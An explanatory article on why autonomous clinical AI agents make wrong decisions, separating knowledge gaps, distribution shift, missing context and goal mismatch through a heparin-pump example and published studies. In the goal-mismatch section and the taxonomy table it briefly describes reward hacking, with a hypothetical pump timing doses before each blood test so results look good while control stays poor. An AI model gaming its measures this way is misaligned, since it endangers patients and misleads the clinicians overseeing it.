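# How Autonomous Clinical AI Systems Fail: Knowledge Gaps, Missing Context and Mismatched Goals

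## Clinical agents and four ways their decisions go wrong

A clinical agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal in patient care by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as asking the patient a question, ordering a test, renewing a prescription or writing to the medical record. It uses the result of each action to choose the next, often with nobody checking each step. Most medical AI does something narrower. For example, a program that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only produces a score, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do about it.

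A clinical agent's decisions can go wrong for at least four reasons. The data it learned from may be incomplete or biased. The patient's case may be unlike those data. The agent may lack an important fact about the patient. Its developers may have given it an objective that differs from good care. These problems can look identical to clinicians at the bedside, since any of them can lead to a wrong dose, but each needs a different fix, which often does nothing for the others.

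### What counts as an agent

Researchers define agents differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of four things: run in a loop where earlier outputs influenced later steps, use outside tools or databases, keep a memory of the task, or coordinate several roles. It excluded plain prediction and single questions with single answers. Under this definition, "agent" refers to the whole system rather than the model inside it. A language model that answers a medical question becomes part of an agent when the software around it lets it search the patient's record and act on what it finds.

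That definition is broad enough to include a program that searches three databases and then writes a paragraph of advice. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, puts the safety boundary between a system that suggests an action and one that executes it. This distinction seems more useful for patients, because a bad action, unlike bad advice, can do harm without first getting past a reader.

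### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system's actions take effect without a person approving each one. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels.

At the lowest level, assisted autonomy, the system drafts and a clinician confirms everything. For example, Sunoh.ai listens to a consultation and writes a note for the clinician to check. At the middle level, cooperative autonomy, the system breaks a task into steps, uses tools and presents a result that the clinician can override before anything happens to the patient. Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, has a tool called "Chart with Art" that searches a patient's data and fills in a set of orders in advance. It fits this level as long as a clinician still signs the orders.

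At the highest level, the system runs a whole workflow and calls in a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully reaches this level. The closest is probably Doctronic's service for renewing existing prescriptions in Utah, although a physician was still reviewing every decision when KSL published *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*

AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to wording billing codes for AI services, divides the upper end more finely. Its authors revised it in May 2026. Software at Level I recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. At Level II the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens, for instance by sending an alert. At Level III it starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician steps in. The practical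 difference is what happens when a busy doctor does nothing: at Level I the patient gets no treatment from the software, and at Levels II and III the treatment goes ahead. (The AMA calls all three levels "autonomous", including the first, where a person still approves every action.)

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A hospital can let the same model draft orders or place them by changing only its permissions, so even a weak model can have a great deal of autonomy.

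Risk does not rise steadily with autonomy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of software that requests prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement to pay before treatment begins. Although the work looks administrative, the software interprets clinical data and submits a request on the hospital's behalf, so a mistake enters another organisation's system before anyone checks it. The risk then depends on how long the error goes unnoticed.

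### Use and evidence in 2026

Most agents in hospitals do office work. Executives interviewed in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* described systems that sort IT requests, reschedule appointments and help with coding. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents to follow up patients after discharge and to handle testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond the pilot departments. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* reports that agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the patient lists of primary care providers. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London was only starting to investigate how to use agents safely when ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) reported on its programme in November.

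Many products called "agents" are also less autonomous than the name suggests. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, one participant said "we don't like autonomy here", and the researchers concluded that healthcare agents mostly provide tightly bounded assistance and leave judgement to people.

There is little evidence about how well these systems work. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July, maps the evidence for 29 agents and grades each from E0 to E3. E0 means no peer-reviewed evaluation. E1 covers early tests on a bench, in simulation or by observation, without any measured effect on patients. E2 requires a prospective study in real clinical work, and E3 requires a randomised or similar trial that shows outcomes patients care about. Twenty agents are at E0, nine are at E1, and none has reached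 E2 or E3.

Even E1 is a low bar here, because two of the nine, from Oracle Health and Salesforce, received that grade based on company or press claims. The search ended in October 2025, so later studies are missing, and the catalogue includes billing and scheduling software that nobody would test in a clinical trial. It also includes only agents that work under human oversight, so it provides little evidence about what happens when that oversight is removed. Still, a later review (Ardic, 2026) similarly found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with few prospective evaluations in routine care.

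### A decision in one formula

An agent never observes the patient's true condition. It has test results, notes and answers to questions, and from these it must estimate what is going on and then act. Decision theory has a standard way to write this down. The system picks the action *a* that maximises

Σₛ P(s | x) × U(s, a)

Here *x* is the information the system has about this patient, and *s* is a state the patient might be in. P(s | x), which the system has learned from data, is the probability of that state given that information. U(s, a) is the system's objective, a number for how good action *a* would be if the patient were in state *s*. For each possible action, the system multiplies the action's value in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results (the Σ). It then takes the action with the highest total.

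Few agents contain these numbers explicitly. A language model produces text, and its "probabilities" and "objective" are implicit in the behaviour it learned in training. The formula still helps locate an error, because each of its parts can be wrong on its own.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) uses an imaginary automated heparin infusion to explain the hazards of autonomous systems, drawing on earlier research into personalised dosing. Heparin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Hospital staff often give it as a continuous infusion and check its effect with a blood test, the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), which measures how long a sample takes to clot. The patient may form a clot if this time is too short, or bleed if it is too long.

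Suppose the latest aPTT is slightly short, and the pump can either raise the rate or leave it alone. Suppose also, with invented figures, that raising the rate scores +10 if the patient tolerates it and −100 if the patient bleeds, and that leaving it alone scores 0. If the pump estimates a 5% chance of bleeding, raising the rate has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That is more than 0, so the pump raises the rate. The two options score equally when the bleeding risk is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

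Now the four failures.

A *knowledge gap* is a fact relevant to the system's intended use that its training data and sources omit or misrepresent. Suppose the hospitals that supplied the training records often failed to record bleeds. The pump would then learn a bleeding risk of 5% for patients whose real risk is 12%, which is an error in P. With the correct risk, the score would be −3.2 and the pump would not change the rate.

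*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used on. Suppose the pump was trained on accurate records of adults, and a ward now connects it to a newborn. *x* includes the baby's age, weight and aPTT, and nothing relevant is missing. But *x* lies outside the range of the training data, so the 5% is a guess based on adults and could be far too high or too low.

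*Missing context* is a fact about this patient or setting that would change the right decision but that the system lacks or does not use. An hour ago, the patient fell and hit his head. A nurse recorded the fall in a note, but the pump reads only laboratory values. If the risk for someone who has just hit his head is 30%, raising the rate scores −23. The pump's 5% estimate may still be accurate as an average for patients with the same laboratory values. The result is a *contextual error*, an output that looks plausible in general but is wrong for this patient.

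*Goal mismatch* is a difference between what a system is built or trained to achieve and what good care requires. Suppose the developers cared mainly about keeping the aPTT in range and gave a bleed a value of −20. The break-even risk then rises from 9% to 33%. Because U is wrong, the pump will raise the rate for a patient with a 20% risk of bleeding, even though it has estimated that risk correctly. In Challen and colleagues' example, the pump learns to deliver heparin just before each aPTT test, which makes the measurement look good but leaves control poor between tests.

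### Telling the four apart

The way to separate them is to change one part of the decision at a time and see whether the action changes:

- Would better data about the patients it was trained on have changed the decision? Then there was a knowledge gap.
- Would experience of this kind of case have changed it? Then there was distribution shift.
- Would one more fact about this patient have changed it? Then context was missing.
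- Would a different objective have changed it, with the same information and the same probabilities? Then there was a goal mismatch.

Often more than one answer is yes. Suppose the pump puts the risk of bleeding at 12% when it is really 20%, and counts a bleed as −50 when it should count −100. Raising the rate scores 2.8, so the pump raises it. Correcting only the probability would lower the score to −2, and correcting only the objective would lower it to −3.2, so either correction would have prevented the error. Investigators who stopped at the first yes would fix one fault and leave the other in place for the next patient.

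Every answer can also be no. Suppose the laboratory switches to a new chemical for the aPTT test, and the same blood now gives a longer time. If the pump had learned from records of both chemicals, it would need only the name of the one in use, so its problem would be missing context. If it had learned only from the old chemical and its input has no field for the name, it would need both the name and records from the new chemical. It could not interpret the name without those records, or identify which chemical produced today's result without the name. When no single change alters the decision, the next step is therefore to test changes in pairs.

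The boundary between a knowledge gap and distribution shift is the least sharp, since both show up as a bad P. Challen and colleagues retell an old story about an American army program that learned to recognise armoured vehicles hidden among trees. It did well on the first set of photographs but no better than chance on the second. In the first set, the pictures with vehicles were all taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to distinguish the weather. The biased training set is a knowledge gap, and the failure appeared only when the weather no longer matched, which is a shift. Both descriptions are correct, and developers need to know about the bias to repair the program, while users need to know about the shift to anticipate when it will fail.

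Some errors fall outside the formula. An agent can choose the right dose but send it to the wrong patient's record, or a tool it relies on can crash. The formula also covers only a single choice, while an agent makes many, and each one changes the information available for the next.

The list of possible actions should also include *abstention*, declining to decide because information or confidence is insufficient, and *escalation*, handing the case to a human clinician. In the newborn's case, calling a doctor would probably be the best action. The pump will choose it only if its developers have made it an option and if P reflects how little information the pump has.

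### The taxonomy of Challen and colleagues

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a list of safety problems for AI systems in general. Challen and colleagues adapted it to medicine and added problems that clinicians already knew from decision-support software. The resulting list has eleven issues, grouped by how soon they expected each to matter. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows which part of the formula above each issue involves.

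| Expected | Issue | What goes wrong | Part of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short term | Distributional shift | Cases in use differ from the training cases | *x* lies outside the data behind P |
| Short term | Insensitivity to impact | The system ignores how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm | U |
| Short term | Black-box decision-making | Nobody can inspect the reasons for an output | None directly; it hides the other faults |
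| Short term | Unsafe failure mode | The system answers despite low confidence or missing information | *x*, and no abstention |
| Medium term | Automation complacency | Busy clinicians stop questioning a system that is usually right | The human reviewer |
| Medium term | Reinforcement of outmoded practice | Old records favour a drug that regulators have since withdrawn | P |
| Medium term | Self-fulfilling prediction | A forecast of poor survival leads to palliative care, which then confirms the forecast | P |
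| Long term | Negative side effects | A ventilator keeps oxygen levels up and damages the lungs | U |
| Long term | Reward hacking | A system scores well on a measure without achieving its purpose | U |
| Long term | Unsafe exploration | A system that learns on the job tries dangerously large doses | How the system gathers data for P |
| Long term | Unscalable oversight | Monitoring takes more time than people can give | The human reviewer |

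The table has no separate row for missing context. The closest is the unsafe failure mode, where a system predicts a low risk of disease even though some relevant data are missing. Leaving out a separate row made sense in 2019, when most medical AI classified an image or a set of measurements that somebody else had chosen, and a clinician combined the result with everything else about the patient. But an agent that takes the history and orders the tests has to find the missing information itself.

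Challen and colleagues thought autonomous systems were a "long way off" in medicine and called the four long-term issues merely theoretical there. That forecast has not held up for narrow tasks. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced what it called the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about prescription renewals (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The forecast still holds for whole episodes of care, if Zhu and colleagues are right that no system fully reaches their third level.

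Challen and colleagues also had a different technology in mind, in which algorithms that keep learning from each patient directly control insulin pumps and ventilators. Many of the agents now entering hospitals are instead language models that read records and operate other software, so the order of the table no longer holds. A model that stays fixed between updates does not experiment with doses to learn, so unsafe exploration remains fairly remote for such systems. But unscalable oversight, which Challen and colleagues also placed in the distant future, does not depend on learning. It arises as soon as agents take more actions in a day than staff have time to check.

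## Incomplete and biased training data

Knowledge gaps, like the heparin pump's underestimate of the bleeding risk, get into models in four main ways. The training data may include too few cases of a disease or too few patients from a particular group. The people who assembled the data may have chosen unrepresentative cases. The labels, the recorded answers the model learns to reproduce, may be unreliable or reflect past bias. Or the data may describe medicine as it was some years ago. These problems need different remedies. For example, more records from the same hospitals would help with scarce cases but would not fix bad labels.

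### Too few cases

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its total error over all the examples. A disease with ten cases in a million examples contributes almost nothing to that total, so the model can score very well while misdiagnosing all ten patients with whichever common disease most resembles theirs.

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and together they affect over 300 million people.

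A similar problem arises when a language model learns from text instead of patient records. *Battle of the Bots* put 126 questions about bone and joint infections to 15 AI tools. One question asked about risk factors for infection after a fracture. The specialist guideline names smoking, which the experts agreed on unanimously, although the supporting studies are weak. Most of the models chose diabetes, kidney disease or high blood pressure instead, probably because these appear so often in writing about infection in general.

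### Unrepresentative cases

A large dataset can still be unrepresentative. Challen and colleagues point out that medical collections often consist of "interesting cases", which doctors kept because they were unusual. A model trained on these collections is inaccurate about what is common.

Developers sometimes distort the sample on purpose. Many algorithms learn best when half the training cases have the disease, so developers duplicate the records of sick patients or remove some records of healthy ones. Suppose a finding is nine times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. In a half-and-half training set, 90% of the people with that finding have the disease. But if only 1% of real patients have the disease, the odds for a patient with the finding are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Unless the developers correct for this, the model will diagnose the disease in far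 too many people.

### Unreliable and biased labels

Experts often disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia. A model trained on their diagnoses has no reliable ground truth to learn from, as Challen and colleagues note, and it will copy some of their inconsistency.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones because ordinary checks of a model miss them. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have some disease, but doctors test women less often, so they find 90% of the cases in men and 60% of those in women. The records then show the disease in 9% of men and 6% of women, and a model trained on them will predict a lower risk for women. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, women will get even fewer tests. Checking the model against other records from the same hospital won't reveal the problem, because those records also list undiagnosed women as healthy, so the model's wrong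 predictions about them are counted as correct.

(A label can also be accurate but stand for the wrong thing, as when developers use the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is. That is a goal mismatch.)

Language models also treat groups of patients differently. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details. One had no social description, and the other 31 assigned the patient to a group, for instance by race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers.

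The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. Because only the description changed, differences in illness can't explain the results. However, the experiment doesn't show where in training these patterns arose. Developers have also since replaced many of the models from that period.

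### Out-of-date knowledge

Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A system trained on arthritis prescriptions from the previous five years would have learned that rofecoxib was a normal choice. Somebody could have deleted the drug from a program of hand-written rules the same day, but a trained model has no single line to delete because the preference is spread across many internal values.

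Developers can block the drug's name from the output, but this doesn't teach the model what to prescribe instead. Challen and colleagues stress that after a sudden change in practice, there are no existing data on the new practice with which to retrain the model. Those data take months or years to build up.

A model can also reinforce the old practice. This is easiest to see when regulators restrict a drug without banning it:

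1. The model keeps recommending the drug, because most of its training records predate the restriction.
2. Some busy clinicians accept the recommendation, or an agent with enough autonomy issues the prescription itself.
3. The new prescriptions enter the patients' records.
4. The developers retrain the model on those records, in which its own advice now looks like fresh evidence that doctors prefer the drug.

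Medical knowledge also goes out of date gradually. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers identify about 260 to 280 new rare diseases every year. If a model's training data end a year before a hospital starts using it, the data will lack most of the diseases identified that year.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a system is right for 95% of the patients in a group that makes up 98% of the population, and for 60% of the remaining 2%. Its overall accuracy is

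0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 93.1% + 1.2% = 94.3%

Suppose a system is 95% accurate for most patients but only 60% accurate for a small group that makes up 2% of them. Its overall accuracy is 94.3%, which looks almost as good as 95%, but a patient in the small group faces a 40% chance of error instead of 5%, eight times as high. Even if the system were wrong about every patient in that group, its overall accuracy would still be 93.1%.

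The average also encourages developers to focus on the patients for whom the system already works well. Raising the small group's accuracy to 95%, the same as the large group's, would add 0.7 percentage points to the overall figure. Raising the large group's accuracy from 95% to 96% would add 0.98 points and leave the small group's accuracy unchanged.

The obvious remedy, reporting results for each group, takes more data than people expect. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a test on 1,000 patients would include only about 20 of its members. If the system is correct for 12 of them, its measured accuracy is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%.

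Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, summarises a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, very few of which examined bias or fairness. Nearly half used questions in the style of medical exams, and 5% used real patient data.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors in the 2010s, is the best-known product with this problem. In July 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported, based on internal IBM documents, that IBM's engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system on synthetic cases, which described hypothetical patients, instead of real patients' records. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. A few specialists in each cancer supplied the recommended treatments.

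The training set was small and contained only cases the doctors thought to invent. Its labels reflected the preferences of a few people at one wealthy American hospital, but IBM sold the product to hospitals in several other countries.

The documents described multiple examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one, the system suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that carries a warning about severe haemorrhage, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that this came from testing and that the patient was hypothetical, so the example is evidence of a dangerous output but not of an injury. It is unclear whether the system had never learned about the warning or had failed to apply it to a case that included bleeding, which would be a problem of missing context.

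IBM no longer sells Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of the data and software of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

### Do larger models close the gaps?

One could object that this example is old and involved a small training set, whereas today's language models have learned from a large share of the medical literature and can look up whatever they missed.

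Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, at least for rare diseases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared language models with Exomiser, an older program built specifically to diagnose rare diseases, on 5,213 cases. Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, while the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. Medfound-176B, a medical model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), did so in 0.1%, compared with 19% for Meditron3-70B, a medical model less than half its size.

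Much stronger models have come out since o1-preview, and they might well beat Exomiser now. But extra capacity only helps a model learn more from what is in the data. A larger model trained on the hospital records that miss 40% of the women with a disease would reproduce the wrong risk more precisely.

### Retrieval and DeepRare

A more promising approach is *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This is a good remedy for out-of-date knowledge because nobody has to retrain the model, and the system can find a drug withdrawal notice on the day the regulator posts it.

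DeepRare, the rare-disease system that Zhao and colleagues built, shows how much outside sources can add. It works roughly as follows:

1. It converts the doctor's description into standard terms for signs and symptoms.
2. It searches the web for literature on those terms and a database for similar past patients.
3. It runs existing diagnostic programs and, if the patient's genetic data are available, ranks the genetic variants.
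4. A language model drafts a list of possible diseases.
5. The system searches again for evidence on each candidate and rejects those that don't hold up. If none survives, it goes back and collects more.

Zhao and colleagues tested language models alone and inside DeepRare. Averaged over five public datasets, GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 26.11% of cases alone and 54.67% inside the system, while DeepSeek-V3 rose from 26.99% to 56.94%. Swapping one language model for another made little difference. These results are strong evidence that the sources and tools supply most of the benefit, but they don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because DeepRare also uses diagnostic programs and checks its own candidate diagnoses.

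The evidence map by Xu and colleagues reports that DeepRare was 70.6% accurate across 3,604 patients, but the original preprint gives that figure for only 109 patients, all of whom had genetic sequencing. Exomiser's accuracy on the same group was 53.2%. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), the version published in *Nature* in February 2026, gives corresponding figures of 69.1% for DeepRare and 55.9% for Exomiser on 168 cases. DeepRare averaged 57.18% when it was given only symptoms.

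That average also combines very different results. In the preprint, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 74% of the patients in MyGene2, a collection of case reports uploaded by scientists and patients, but for only 29% of 1,875 patients from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues expected hospital cases to be harder, since published cases tend to be typical and well documented. The 29% figure is therefore more relevant to a hospital considering how DeepRare would perform on its own patients.

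The preprint also reports 100% accuracy for 1,013 of 2,919 diseases. The 6,401 cases average only about two patients per disease, so a perfect score may mean that the system was right about one person.

Three specialists also reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among DeepRare's top five diagnoses. In 41%, the system gave too much weight to some findings and too little to others. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that symptoms alone can't distinguish from the correct one. Factual errors in its reasoning and misuse of the retrieved evidence accounted for 2.5% each. More documents would probably not have helped with most of these failures, and a genetic test was needed to tell the lookalike diseases apart.

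### General models against specialised clinical tools

Products built around retrieval can do worse than general-purpose models on medical benchmarks. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and their colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported this in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that use retrieved medical literature to answer clinicians' questions.

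The general models did best on two public sets of test questions. Reviewers objected that the questions might have been in these models' training data, and that a model made by OpenAI was grading answers on a test made by OpenAI. In response, the researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three models from different companies. They also added 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's own GPT system during their work. The journal's *Peer Review File* describes this part of the study, in which twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

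| System | Mean rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but no system produced significantly more harmful or invented content than the others. OpenEvidence scored especially low on clarity (2.84), so part of its deficit came from how it wrote, which has little to do with what information it could find.

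Later the same month, the preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the reverse. In this study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions, again without knowing which system wrote them. Each system's score was its share of wins minus its share of losses. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Answer length explains some of the difference. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

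Both studies raise questions about conflicts of interest. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused the NYU Langone researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The company says they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their interests as the rules required. For the preprint, OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent the surveys and paid the physicians, although none of the authors is affiliated with the company.

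There is a simpler problem as well. NYU Langone took its questions from people who were using a GPT system, and GPT beat the clinical tools. Feng and colleagues took theirs from people who were using OpenEvidence, and OpenEvidence won. People tend to bring a tool the questions it handles well, so each set may have favoured the home side. (OpenEvidence also led on a public set of questions in the preprint, but by less.)

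Neither study shows whether retrieval works, because both compared finished products that also differ in their underlying model, hidden instructions, answer length and layout. Measuring the effect of retrieval would require running the same model with and without it. Both headline results are also averages, so they could hide a badly served 2%, as the 94.3% figure does.

### Evidence that nobody collected

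Retrieval can only find what somebody has written down. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) shows how often that is a problem. General language models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of its questions, and the retrieval system OpenEvidence did so for 24%. ChatRWD reached 58%. It runs a new study on existing patient records instead of relying on published papers, for example by comparing people who took one drug with people who took another. Its advantage was greatest on novel questions, such as those about patients whose other illnesses or medicines keep them out of clinical trials.

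The reviewers could tell which system had written each answer, and today's models would surely do better. Still, OpenEvidence and ChatRWD together left about a third of the questions without a good answer. A new study of existing records also fails if they include too few such patients or if the hospital never wrote down the outcome.

Better search can't make up for missing data. Suppose a trial gave a drug to 3,000 people and none had a serious bleed. With 95% confidence, the risk for people like them is below about 0.1%. But if only 15 of them had kidney failure, then at the same confidence level the data rule out only a risk above about 18% for patients with that condition. An agent that retrieves the trial's paper and reads it perfectly still can't tell from it whether the drug is safe for a patient with kidney failure. It can make an informed guess, as a doctor would, from what is known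 about similar drugs or how the kidneys clear them.

Retrieval may even make such a guess more dangerous, because the answer comes with a real citation to a large trial. To be safe, the agent has to notice that the trial included almost no patients like this one, then abstain or call a doctor. Filling the gap in the evidence requires studying more patients with kidney failure.

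## Situations unlike the training data

A model can be accurate at the hospital that supplied its training records but inaccurate at another hospital, or at the same one five years later, because the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained on. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and it can happen even if the developers collected their data carefully.

### Three forms of shift

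Bayes' rule splits P(s | x), the probability in the decision formula, into parts:

P(s | x) = P(x | s) × P(s) / P(x)

P(s) is how common the state is, P(x | s) is how often patients in that state show these signs, and P(x) is how often anyone shows them.

*The patients change.* A given set of signs still means what it used to, but the model now meets combinations of signs it rarely or never saw. Challen and colleagues expect this for a program that learned from photographs of skin lesions that doctors had already decided to biopsy, if someone uses it to screen the general public. (Cancer is also rarer in the general public, so real shifts are often mixtures.)

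*The frequency of disease changes*, but sick patients look the same as before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere.

*The relation between signs and disease changes.* The same finding can come to mean something different, as it did when the laboratory switched to a new chemical for the aPTT test.

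The second form is the easiest to fix because it requires only one new number, the current frequency. Fixing the first requires examples of the new patients. Fixing the third requires new cases with known diagnoses, and leaving the old cases in the training set may do harm.

Shift doesn't always matter. Challen and colleagues mention a sepsis detector that learned from intensive care patients and still worked in a community hospital.

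### Shift or knowledge gap?

One way to tell a knowledge gap from distribution shift is to test the model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, using independently checked diagnoses. If the model does badly there, it has a knowledge gap within its intended use. If it does well there and fails only elsewhere or later, the cause is shift.

The heparin pump trained on records with missing bleeds made errors with the adults it was built for, while the pump on the newborn ward may have been accurate for every adult but was used on newborns. This difference also affects who can prevent the failure. Developers can look for the first problem, a knowledge gap, before they sell a system. The second, shift, often starts with a hospital decision that the developers never hear about, such as buying a new scanner.

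### When a disease becomes rarer

The table shows the results of a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients when the disease is common and when it is rare. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it detects 80% of the patients who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of those who don't.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
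| True alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

The test is the same in both columns. For each patient who needed antibiotics, an agent that started them after every alert would treat about one patient unnecessarily in the first column and about six in the second.

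The correction is quick to make using odds. An alert is eight times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (80% versus 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight. If 10% of patients have the disease, an alert raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. If 2% have it, the odds rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%. Anyone who knows the disease's new frequency can do this without retraining the model.

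Results for real sepsis alerts resemble those in the second column. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospitalisations, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alerts were true. On a ward where 10% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 36% of alerts true.

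### Models that went out of date

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease.

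A model's calibration, or how closely its predicted risks match actual rates, can worsen while its AUC stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe several models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Researchers trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. According to Challen and colleagues, false positives rose as the injury became rarer.

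The lower frequency probably explains only part of this. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, a fall from 7.7% to 6.2% would reduce the share of alerts that are true from 40% to 35%, and would add fewer than two false alerts per 1,000 patients. Over those years, patients also became older, took more medicines and more often had a history of cancer or diabetes.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, is a more extreme case. A study examined its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The predictions rose because the patients were older, while better anaesthesia and surgical care may have made the same risk factors less deadly. If so, the relation between signs and outcome changed, and the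 model could not detect this from its inputs.

The same thing can happen when a model moves to a new place. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) reports an AUC of nearly 0.90 for a thyroid cancer model at a new hospital, where only about 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 the model predicted. The model would still be good for choosing which patients to see first, but an agent that treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would treat too many.

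### The second scanner

Google's DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends how urgently to refer the patient (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*). One set of networks labels the tissues in the scan, and a second set uses this map to choose one of four referral options. The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients, an error rate similar to that of the two best specialists.

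They then gave it scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's scanner, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. The disease categories and the hospital were the same, but the same tissue looked different in the images, and the first stage labelled some of it as extra layers of retina. The researchers retrained only that stage, adding 152 scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. The second stage needed no changes because it works from a map of the tissues, which means the same thing whichever scanner took the scan.

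This result is encouraging for anyone who knows that a shift has happened. But Moorfields routinely used both machines, so a hospital could have caused the failure without doing anything unusual.

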